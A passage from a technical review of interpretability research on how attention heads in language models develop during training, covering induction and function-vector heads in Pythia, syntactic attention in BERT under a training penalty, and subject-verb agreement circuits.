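Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found these heads by activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They first ran the model on many antonym prompts and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the example answers, which gives prompts like "hot: small, big: dry, wet: cold, early:". The words and the format stay the same, but the examples no longer show a consistent relationship, so the model is less likely to answer "late". Finally, they ran the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from the correct prompts:

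$$\text{FV score} = p(\text{late} \mid \text{shuffled, head patched}) - p(\text{late} \mid \text{shuffled})$$

If patching a head raises the probability of "late" from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on this prompt. Its overall score is the average over many prompts and tasks. The patched output is an average over prompts that ask about different words, so it mostly carries the task those prompts have in common.

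In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads and added up their average outputs for a task. They call the sum a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model raised GPT-J's average accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples. The function vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x' means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

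At the final colon of a prompt, these heads attend mostly to the example answers. An induction head would attend to the same words, because "cold", "small" and "dry" all followed earlier colons. It would then promote those words, whereas a function-vector head passes on information about the task. Todd and colleagues found that only some of the ten heads attend like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens.

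### The order in Pythia

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave every head in 12 models an induction score and a function-vector score, then compared the top 2% on each. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. They are still related, since in most models the function-vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score.

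The study examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models to see how the heads developed. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, which fits the dates in the previous section. Function-vector scores began to rise at about step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept rising slowly until the end of training. Eight checkpoints are too few to date either change precisely, but induction heads came first in all seven models.

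Part of the delay may come from how the heads are scored. The induction score measures only where a head attends, while the function-vector score measures the head's effect on the answer, which also depends on the rest of the model. If the later layers have not yet learned any antonyms, no head can raise the probability of "late", however well it represents the task. A head could therefore start to carry task information before its function-vector score rises.

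Many of the heads that ended training as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in it, comparable to those of specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then gradually fell as their function-vector scores rose. The fall means these heads changed where they attended on repeated random tokens, not only what they copied.

Yin and Steinhardt found no conversions in the other direction, since the final induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout training. The timing makes this asymmetry less striking, because a function-vector head could only turn into an induction head after function-vector heads existed, and by then the induction scores had levelled off.

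### Separating the two by ablation

Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated 1% to 20% of the heads in the finished models and measured few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on tasks the model has to infer from ten examples in the prompt. Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating induction heads, which lowered it more than ablating random heads.

The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads complicates this comparison, especially when the ablation covers many heads. A second set of ablations therefore left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact when induction heads were removed, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it severely. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds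 mattered about equally.

The result was different for the measure Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In all but the smallest models, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference narrowed as models got larger. The two measures evidently capture different abilities, and the older evidence that induction heads drive "in-context learning" applies mainly to the measure Olsson and colleagues used.

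BERT's ability to handle subject-object swaps collapsed without three of its early heads. In the larger models here, by contrast, the early heads that remained induction heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy, so the function-vector heads in the finished model cannot depend on them much. If induction heads served as building blocks, they did so mainly by turning into function-vector heads or by helping earlier in training.

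Induction heads may well have helped with few-shot learning earlier in training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector scores rose, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads produced this initial improvement. Some of their tasks, such as picking the first item in a list, have the answer in the prompt, so copying could account for part of the improvement. Ablating induction heads at an early checkpoint would test this, but Yin and Steinhardt ablated them in fully trained models.

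### Two explanations for the conversion

One of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures about why heads convert is that induction is a precursor. It gives the model a simple way to use its context, and heads stop using it once the better mechanism develops. This fits the order of emergence, the one-way conversions and the slightly deeper position of function-vector heads in the network. It does not explain the function-vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training. A head can therefore become a function-vector head without first being an induction head, though other heads in the same model may still have helped it develop.

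The other conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. The heads would then keep performing induction, and their induction scores would fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider the ablations a serious problem for this conjecture, because removing function-vector heads without strong induction behaviour still hurts few-shot accuracy.

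That objection is weaker than it looks, because the exclusion spares only heads in the top 2% by induction score, and most function-vector heads score around the 90th to 95th percentile. In the seven models where the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads don't overlap, the exclusion doesn't change which function-vector heads are removed. The data therefore do not rule out that the ablated heads also used induction to some degree.

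### Training without a reward for copying

If induction heads are not just a precursor but a necessary step, function-vector heads should develop later or not at all without them. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tests this with a training method called HAPAX. The model still reads ordinary text, but the training loss omits every token the model could have predicted by copying. In "the old dog and the old cat", the loss omits the second "old" because "old" has already followed "the".

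The researchers trained two billion-parameter models for 19,900 steps, one normally and one with HAPAX. At the end, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's in relative terms, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads. Skipping tokens does not by itself have this effect. After 5,000 steps, a model that skipped the same number of randomly chosen tokens repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

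The HAPAX model nevertheless learned tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. On 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%, although in some the right answer can appear among the examples because there are few possible answers. When the researchers excluded those cases, the HAPAX model did better than the normal model, 22.1% against 15.1%, and the two models acquired the ability at similar times. Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model, and its performance on these tasks depended on them.

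This is good evidence against the strong version of the precursor idea, with some reservations. HAPAX weakens induction heads without eliminating them, and a few weak ones might be enough to start the process. A stricter version, which also skips near-copies such as the same word with and without a leading space, cut repetition accuracy by 89%. When the answer was absent from the examples, this version still beat the normal model on 16 of the 26 tasks that showed a significant difference. Training also stopped at step 19,900, soon after function-vector scores begin to rise in Pythia (about step 16,000), so the runs show that the heads can form but not whether they would become as strong as usual. The main comparison uses one training run per method.

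### The same order in grown and looped models

Both of those studies use Pythia or its training recipe. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) tracks the same two kinds of head in models with different architectures and training data. The main comparison is between three models with 36 layers of computation. The ordinary model trains all its layers from the start, the looped model applies a block of eight layers twice, and the grown model starts with four layers and periodically duplicates its middle four until it has 36. The copies begin with identical weights and then train separately.

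Function-vector heads emerged later than induction heads in this study too. Each curve comes from a single training run, and the first checkpoint is at step 2,000, too late to show when the induction heads began to form. The study therefore confirms the order in which the two types of head emerge, but not how far apart they emerge.

Duplication lets us trace a head's ancestry. The grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten of the 12 come from just two of those heads, both in layer 2, which already had high induction scores before the first duplication. The 12 strongest function-vector heads descend from eight ancestors, and six of the 12 come from two heads in layer 3. The main lineages are thus separate, but conversion remains possible because the layer-3 heads could have passed through an induction phase of their own. Kapl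 and colleagues traced each group by its own score, so their curves do not show whether any head changed from one function to the other.

Their ablations reproduce the split between the two measures in all three models. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement from early to late tokens. Removing induction heads also did more damage later in the text, as expected if more text provides more to copy.

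The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, for both kinds of ability. Given eight examples, the grown model also solved about 7 percentage points more grade-school mathematics problems than the ordinary one. If induction heads were shortcuts, we might expect heavier reliance on them to go with worse few-shot learning. This evidence is only suggestive, because there was one run per model and the models differed in many other ways.

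### When the more general strategy fades

A later mechanism can also displace an earlier one that generalises better. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images followed by a query image. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, and every character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label from a matching image or memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters.

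The researchers tested copying by giving characters new labels in each sequence, and memory by leaving out any matching image. Accuracy on the copying test rose early, peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the memory test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, so the decline in copying did not show in the loss curve. Earlier work with the same set-up had stopped training at 500,000 steps, before the peak.

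Copying is the more general strategy here because it still works when the labels change. Singh and colleagues describe its disappearance as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. The network learned copying first, so the strategy a network learns first is not always the shortcut.

They attribute the decline to competition for space in the residual stream. Wider networks, which have more of this space, kept the copying strategy longer. To check whether width simply makes copying easier, they also trained networks on data that permitted only one strategy. Extra width consistently helped memorisation but not copying, which supports the competition account. A moderate penalty on large weights prevented the decline throughout training. The penalty also helped when applied only to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This suggests that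 the network stores the memorised labels outside its attention heads.

Kapl and colleagues saw the same rise and decline in their runs on this task. Copying declined less in grown and looped networks than in an ordinary 12-layer one. But an ordinary four-layer network did about as well as the grown one, so starting shallow may matter more than growing. None of these experiments shows that large language models lose their ability to learn from context when trained longer.

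### How the two strategies share heads

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the internals of a smaller version of this system, with two attention-only layers and two labelled images before the query. They found that, in its final strategy, the network stores in its weights which label belongs to the query, but can produce that label only if the label appears in the context. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

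Suppose character A always has label 24 in training and character B always has label 25. The query is a new image of A, and C is a different character.

| Test | Context | Answer by copying | Answer by the hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | A 24, B 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Labels swapped | A 25, B 24 | 25 | 24 |
| New labels | A 0, B 1 | 0 | Guess |
| No matching image | C 24, B 25 | Guess | 24 |

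Swapping the labels shows which strategy dominates. Copying dominated at first, copying and the hybrid strategy coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and the hybrid strategy dominated after that.

Copying uses the two-head circuit from the first section. First-layer heads attend from each label to the character before it and record that character at the label's position, and second-layer heads copy the label whose record matches the query. In the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead. Singh and colleagues believe these heads convert the label into a stored representation of a typical character with that label, though they could not verify this directly. The second-layer heads can then match the query to a record and copy the label at that position, as before.

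They tested this by combining weights from different points in training. When they gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training, each checkpoint after the initial jump behaved almost exactly as it originally had. When they instead froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing from then on. The switch from copying to the hybrid strategy therefore happens in the first layer, and the second layer works for both strategies.

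Sharing also helps copying to emerge. A network trained on data on which only copying worked got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when given a frozen second layer from a fully trained hybrid network. Those weights might have retained traces of earlier copying, so the researchers repeated the test with a network trained only on data suited to the hybrid strategy. Its second layer enabled copying if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. Before that, the layer had not learned enough, and afterwards it had probably become too specialised.

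Copying emerges before the hybrid strategy that replaces it, but the hybrid strategy can develop without copying. It still developed when first-layer heads were prevented from attending to the previous token, which disables copying. Even a one-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy.

### Why the earlier strategy loses

Singh and colleagues capture this mix of cooperation and competition in a small model with four vectors. The vectors *b* and *c* stand for the shared second layer, *a* for first-layer heads that attend to the previous token, and *d* for first-layer heads that attend to the label itself. Starred vectors are the targets:

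$$\mathcal{L} = \bigl(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \mu\bigr)\,\lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are present. Perfecting either strategy would bring the product of the two error terms to zero, except that μ keeps the copying term above zero, so only the hybrid strategy can remove the loss entirely. The last term penalises having both *a* and *d*, which represents competition for the first layer.

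In the simulations, *d* has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20, which makes the hybrid strategy slower to learn. When μ and α are both 0.1, the copying strategy forms first, and then *a* shrinks to zero as *d* grows. When μ is zero, the copying strategy also forms first, but it stays.

This suggested a way to preserve copying in the real network. The query image and its match in the context are normally different drawings of the same character, so they match only approximately. When the researchers made the images identical, copying had no remaining disadvantage, and it persisted to the end of training. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network. Whether the early strategy survived depended on a detail of the training data unrelated to how early it appeared.

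### Consequences for finding shortcuts

Ablation can show that a finished network depends on an early head, but not that the head still does what it did early in training. In the finished two-layer network, cutting the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys lowers accuracy on the test without a matching image from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. By then the first-layer heads have stopped acting as previous-token heads, so someone who had identified them as such early in training might wrongly conclude that the final strategy depends on that behaviour. The same mistake is possible with BERT's nine core heads, because Bhaskar and colleagues did not follow their functions through fine-tuning.

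If a shortcut and a general solution shared a second layer in this way, removing the shared heads would destroy both. Targeting the inputs to those heads would work better, because the two strategies differ there.

Sharing heads also does not mean that the later mechanism needed the earlier one to develop. Testing this requires blocking the earlier mechanism during training. Two experiments did so at least in part, one by suppressing copying with HAPAX and the other by blocking previous-token attention in the two-layer network. The later mechanism still developed in both.

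## Syntactic attention in BERT pretraining: what happens when it is delayed or blocked

Unlike in those two experiments, blocking an early mechanism during BERT's training harmed a later ability. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) pretrained BERT with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words, and the model became worse at grammar. They kept the penalty on throughout some runs and lifted it at a chosen point in others, so the experiment also tests whether it matters when the heads form.

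### Scoring syntactic attention

A dependency parse links every word in a sentence, except the main verb, to a parent, which is the word it modifies or completes. In "Small birds build ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "build". Some of BERT's heads each specialise in one type of link, such as the link between an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

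To score it, they let each head guess the parent of each word *i*. The guess is the word *j* with the strongest attention link to *i* in either direction:

$$\text{guess}(i) = \arg\max_j \ \max(A_{ij}, A_{ji})$$

For each type of link, they then pick the head whose predictions are most often correct. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of all words for which these heads predict the correct parent. The table gives an example with two invented heads.

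| Word | Parent | Type of link | Head A's guess | Head B's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | birds | adjective | **birds** | build |
| ugly | nests | adjective | **nests** | build |
| birds | build | subject | small | **build** |
| nests | build | object | ugly | birds |

Head A is best for adjectives and head B for subjects, but neither finds the parent of the object. The score is three out of four, or 75%. In a real model with 144 heads, at least one head would probably get any given link in a single sentence right by luck, so Chen and colleagues used 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*.

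A head can score high without following grammar. English adjectives usually come right before their nouns, so a head could find many adjectives' parents by position alone. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) uses a stricter standard, studying GPT-2 heads that find a verb's subject at least 10% more often than a rule that always picks the most common position.

### Attention first, grammar second

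Chen and colleagues tested grammar with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT does not directly give a probability for a whole sentence, so they masked each token in turn and added up the log probabilities:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid \text{all the other tokens})$$

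The model is right if the acceptable sentence scores higher, and guessing would give 50%.

In three ordinary BERT models trained with different random seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 updates, or 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. (The paper's table captions give 13 million tokens for 100,000 updates, but the stated batch size implies 13 billion.) UAS jumped in the first part of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply in the second part.

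Their rule dates each rise to the checkpoint where the curve bends upwards most sharply:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \ \bigl[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\bigr] - \bigl[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\bigr]$$

For the example curve in the first section (0.02, 0.03, 0.12, 0.45, 0.60, 0.63), this quantity is largest at 30 million tokens, where it is 0.24 ((0.45 − 0.12) − (0.12 − 0.03)). The rule therefore dates a head's emergence to the start of its steepest rise.

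The jumps do not seem to be artefacts of measurement. The learning-rate warm-up had ended at 10,000 updates, and the jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, or measured progress by how far the weights had moved. Five public reproductions of BERT also show both rises, but the rises occur within the first 20,000 updates, and there are too few checkpoints to tell which came first. The evidence for the order in BERT therefore comes from three runs.

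The amount of distinct text matters as well as the number of updates. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained a smaller BERT on fixed datasets of different sizes, with five runs each. They evaluated the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and found that UAS rose sharply once the dataset passed a certain size. In ordinary pretraining, the model sees more distinct text as it makes more updates, so Chen and colleagues' curves cannot separate the two effects.

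The order alone is weak evidence that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. Across 25 public BERT models that differ only in their random seed, those with a higher UAS did no better on BLiMP. (The paper gives an R² of −317 for this comparison. An ordinary fitted line has an R² between 0 and 1 on its own data, so this one must have been calculated differently.) *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) likewise finds that how well a classifier can read a sentence's parse from a model's vectors does not explain the model's scores on grammar tests.

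However, all 25 models may have had enough syntactic attention for grammar, so that having more made no difference. Testing whether grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention at all requires training a model without it.

### What the penalty changes

Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \Bigl(\max_{\text{heads}} A_{ij} + \max_{\text{heads}} A_{ji}\Bigr)$$

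The sum runs over all pairs of words that an automatic parser has linked, and each maximum is over all the heads in the model. If the strongest attention from "nests" to "build" in any head is 0.7, and the strongest in the other direction is 0.2, the pair adds 0.9 to the sum. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative one promotes it. For suppression, λ was 0.001. At that value, a text with 400 pairs that each add 0.9 would have a penalty of 0.36, which is substantial next to a prediction loss of about 1.8.

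The penalty also affects attention that has nothing to do with grammar. Many dependency links join neighbouring words, as three of the four in "Small birds build ugly nests" do, so a head that always attends to the next word would raise the penalty without tracking grammar. Chen and colleagues concede that the penalty may act on something closely associated with syntactic attention, but they point out that BLiMP accuracy always began to rise after UAS did, even when they changed when UAS rose. The same pattern would appear, though, if both depended on attention to nearby words.

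A control run could separate these explanations by penalising pairs of words that are equally far apart but have no dependency link. Chen and colleagues report no such run. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) has a better design, though it uses a much smaller task. It blocks selected directions of weight change while a model learns induction, and compares this with two matched controls. In all five seeds, the model with the selected directions blocked had the lowest accuracy after 7,000 updates.

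### Suppression throughout training

Each row in the table averages three runs. For GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model before testing it. GLUE and BLiMP scores are percentages, and "100k" and "300k" are numbers of updates.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100k | Loss, 300k | GLUE, 100k | GLUE, 300k | BLiMP, 100k | BLiMP, 300k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
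| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 69 | 73 | 67 | 62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 59 | 63 | 74 | 77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75 | 1.55 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 76 |

Suppression made the model worse at grammar than its overall performance would explain. After 300,000 updates, the suppressed model had almost the same loss as the ordinary model at 100,000 (1.76 and 1.77) and a similar GLUE score, but its BLiMP accuracy was 12 points lower. The promoted model predicted masked words much worse than either but matched the ordinary model on BLiMP.

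Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong. The suppressed model still got 62% of the pairs right after 300,000 updates, and they say themselves that it eventually develops other ways to represent some of the necessary information. Suppression had by then removed about half of the ordinary model's 25-point margin over guessing. This figure is uncertain because both BLiMP averages have a standard error of 5 points. The 13-point gap between the models is about 1.8 times its own standard error, and with three runs each it could still be due to chance.

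Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) adopt the stronger reading in *Position*, where they cite the study as showing that internal syntactic structure causes models to learn grammatical rules (Naomi Saphra is an author of both papers). They also warn that even high-level findings can depend on the random seed, which is a reason to want more than three runs here.

Promoting syntactic attention did not improve the model's grammar. It lowered the loss early in training, but the promoted model soon fell behind, and its BLiMP score of 77% is well within the error of the ordinary model's 75%. But in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), pushing attention towards the right pattern let a model learn an artificial task in under 1,000 updates. Without that push, it had made almost no progress in 10,000. The researchers in that study knew exactly which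 positions the task required. A dependency parse is only part of what a model needs to predict a missing word, and attention that follows the parse leaves less for everything else.

A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters to write out each sentence together with its parse. Models with ordinary attention did at least as well as models whose attention had to follow the parse, including on grammar tests.

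### Lifting the penalty early or late

The abstract of *Sudden Drops in the Loss* states that briefly suppressing syntactic attention improves the model. This claim rests mainly on runs in which Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty on syntactic attention after 3,000 updates. At 100,000 updates, the loss in these runs was 0.02 lower than in ordinary training, so the model typically gave the right token about 2% more probability. GLUE and BLiMP scores did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues picked 3,000 from several release points because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 updates, so part of the advantage may be luck. The advantage had disappeared by 300,000 updates.

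The more interesting effect is on the heads, where UAS jumped earlier and higher after brief suppression than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns certain associations between words faster under the penalty, and that these later help it develop syntactic attention.

However, the penalty ended at 3,000 updates, long before syntactic attention normally emerges at around 20,000, so it cannot have removed syntactic heads. It must have changed whatever the attention heads were doing at that stage, plausibly attending to neighbouring words.

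Lifting the penalty later did lasting harm. In runs with the penalty on throughout, the loss dropped abruptly at around 6,000 updates, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the start of an alternative strategy. When they lifted the penalty well after this point, UAS never made its usual jump, and the finished model was somewhat worse than an ordinary one. Models for which it was lifted during the drop had the worst loss, GLUE and BLiMP scores, and came last on every group of BLiMP tasks except ellipsis. The results were similar when Chen and colleagues compared the models 50,000 updates after the penalty was lifted, so that each had the same time to recover.

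The model did not adopt the alternative strategy first and syntactic attention second within 100,000 updates. Chen and colleagues infer that it cannot, which is a stronger claim than the runs support. The damage from removing the penalty during the drop may have little to do with syntax. Chen and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that any change to the training objective might do harm while the network is changing quickly. Switching off an unrelated penalty at the same moment would test this.

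The paper is also inconsistent about whether the model has a critical period, a window in which it must learn something or lose the chance. The introduction says such a period ends when the alternative strategy begins. An appendix says the term does not apply, because the model acquires syntactic attention as soon as the penalty allows. The appendix is right about short suppression, but after long suppression the usual jump never occurred.

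### The competing strategy

Chen and colleagues explain these results by simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions first. They argue that syntactic attention is a simple strategy that the model learns early, and that it crowds out another useful strategy that uses words from further away.

The evidence for the other strategy comes from the suppressed models. At the drop around 6,000 updates, these models became better at predicting a masked word from a long stretch of surrounding text, and only later from shorter stretches. Their attention also depended less on distance, so nearby words no longer received most of it. Part of this could be a direct effect of the penalty, which discourages attention to many nearby words whatever strategy the model learns. The paper is also inconsistent about how concentrated the attention was. In the text, its entropy is higher than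 in ordinary BERT, meaning it was more spread out, but in a figure caption the entropy is lower. Only the caption fits the claim that these models focus on a few words.

It is hard to justify calling syntactic attention the simpler of the two strategies. Chen and colleagues argue that it must be simple because people can interpret it, and they note that the model's internal representations became less complex just before it emerged. Neither is a measurement of the strategy itself, such as the description length that Lovering and colleagues used for features. Judged by when each strategy is learned, the alternative looks simpler, because models with syntactic attention suppressed learned it at about 6,000 updates, while syntactic attention normally takes until about 20,000. Chen and colleagues compare the alternative to a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

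The dates raise another problem. In ordinary training, something seems to delay the alternative strategy well past 6,000 updates, and syntactic heads cannot be responsible before they exist. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, describe a mechanism that might be. The gradient for an attention score is proportional to the attention weight that the position already has:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = A_j \Bigl(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_j} - \sum_k A_k \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_k}\Bigr)$$

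If a head already puts 99% of its attention on one token, the other tokens have weights of 0.01 or less, so the head learns very slowly that one of them would be more useful. In a small model of computer code, attention first settled on separators such as "=" and ";", and the model learned which earlier variable it needed only after its attention had moved away from them. Nobody has tested whether early attention to neighbouring words slows BERT's learning in the same way, but if it does, that would explain why penalizing this attention brought the alternative strategy forward.

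There is also no evidence that syntactic attention is a shortcut. Chen and colleagues report no test like HANS in which it leads the model to wrong answers. Suppressing it made the model worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which is more consistent with a building block than a shortcut. It may still compete with other useful strategies early in training, but that wouldn't imply that either it or they are shortcuts.

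### Left-to-right models

Aoyama and Wilcox applied a similar syntactic penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models, in the experiment on human reading times described earlier. Without the penalty, UAS rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. It rose briefly and then fell to almost zero with λ at 0.001, and hardly rose with λ at 0.01. From about the time UAS rose in the unpenalised model, that model did best on BLiMP and the strongly penalised one did worst. Full suppression therefore also harms at least one small left-to-right model, though apparently each setting was run only once.

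The order of events in BERT holds only partly in other models. In Pythia, UAS passed the threshold at about 0.5 billion tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply right after. In the small GPT-2 models, BLiMP accuracy had been rising since 4 million tokens. It stopped rising while UAS jumped, then resumed, so these models learned some grammar before they had much syntactic attention.

Aoyama and Wilcox kept the penalty on throughout training. Chen and colleagues lifted it partway through some runs, and no published study seems to have repeated those runs in BERT or any other model.

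Whether a finished model still uses its syntactic heads is a separate matter. Timkey and Linzen tested this on GPT-2 with 48 sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is", where "amused" would fit the woman and "dusty" the window. They measured the probability of "amused" when the model had to choose between the two words, and rescaled it using two simpler sentences:

$$\sigma = \frac{p(\text{full sentence}) - p(\text{“The window is”})}{p(\text{“The woman is”}) - p(\text{“The window is”})}$$

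For this sentence, σ is (0.94 − 0.042)/(0.96 − 0.042) = 0.98. A value near 1 means the model treats the woman as the subject, and a value near 0 means it treats the window as the subject.

They then forced the four heads that normally attend from verbs to subjects to attend only to the wrong noun. The average σ fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly favoured the true subject. The four heads did not have a significantly larger effect than four random ones on this measure, but they did on a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words.

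The averages are less reliable than they look because in two sentences, the two reference probabilities are so close together that σ is about 4. Without these sentences, the average before the intervention is 0.79 instead of 0.94. Timkey and Linzen do not list each sentence's value after the intervention, so the real size of the drop is unclear.

They offer two explanations for the weak effect. Other parts of GPT-2 may also carry information about the subject, or the heads may be left over from an earlier stage of training when they mattered more. The second explanation would fit Chen and colleagues' results, since heads can be important for learning grammar even if the finished model doesn't need them. But syntactic heads are not always leftovers. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, amplifying three heads in the finished Pythia 1B maintained or improved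 its BLiMP accuracy on sentences where a word such as "what" belongs to a later verb. It also helped with subject-verb agreement when other words separated the subject from the verb.

GPT-2 has no public training checkpoints, so Timkey and Linzen could not test whether its heads mattered more earlier in training. Pythia has them, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that its models learn subject-verb agreement within about 2,000 updates.

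## Subject-verb agreement in Pythia: the ability stays while the heads change

Those 2,000 updates are about 1.4% of Pythia's training. Accuracy on agreement changes by only a few points after that, but the heads and neurons that produce it change a great deal. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues tracked them through training in Pythia 1B and in ten runs of Pythia 410M with different random seeds. Their results bear on how much knowing when an ability emerged tells us about the heads a finished model uses.

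### Measuring a head's share

In "The keys to the cabinet", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Yao and colleagues used templates to write 192 test pairs of this kind. The two sentences in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". A model gets the pair right if it prefers a singular verb after the first and a plural verb after the second. A model that always chose the singular, or always agreed with the nearest noun, would score 0%.

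The agreement gap measures how strongly the model prefers one verb form:

$$G = \ln \frac{p(\text{is} \mid \text{The key to the cabinet})}{p(\text{are} \mid \text{The key to the cabinet})}$$

If "is" has a probability of 0.20 and "are" has 0.01, the gap is ln 20, or about 3.0. When the subject is "keys", the gap, still computed as ln("is"/"are"), should be negative.

Two measures then show how much of the gap depends on a head or a group of neurons:

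$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

*G*(ablated) is the gap after mean ablation. *G*(swapped) is the gap when the component's activations come from the other sentence in the pair, and *G*(other) is the gap when the model simply reads that other sentence. At the end of training, Pythia 1B has an average gap of 3.48 on the first sentences and −3.48 on the others. Ablating head L13.H7 reduces the gap to 1.15, and swapping its output takes it to −1.25:

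$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 1.15}{3.48} = 0.67, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 + 1.25}{3.48 + 3.48} = 0.68$$

This one head therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the model's preference.

### Early learning and late errors

At steps 256 and 512, the models prefer singular verbs whatever the subject, and none gets even 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000 they have learned the task.

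| | Accuracy, step 2,000 | Accuracy, end | Gap, step 2,000 | Gap, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M (median of ten runs) | 96.9% | 91.7% | 3.35 | 3.39 |
| Pythia 1B | 99.0% | 94.8% | 3.21 | 3.48 |

The fall in Pythia 1B's accuracy is an increase from two wrong pairs to ten. The final errors occur where the noun before the verb differs in number from the subject, for example when the model prefers a plural verb after "The guard near the doctors". Yao and colleagues suggest that the model may be making attraction errors, which people also make.

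We would expect these errors if the model had come to rely more on a surface cue, the number of the nearest noun. This cue is easy to use because the nearest noun is the last word before the verb, so its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb, while a head has to move the subject's number there.

Still, this is weak evidence of a growing shortcut. The model follows the subject in nearly 95% of pairs, and its average gap in favor of the right verb grew. Yao and colleagues do not separately report how the gap changed for sentences with mismatched nouns, which would show whether the nearby noun gained influence. Eight extra errors in one run could also be a fluctuation between checkpoints, although the median for the smaller models fell by a similar amount.

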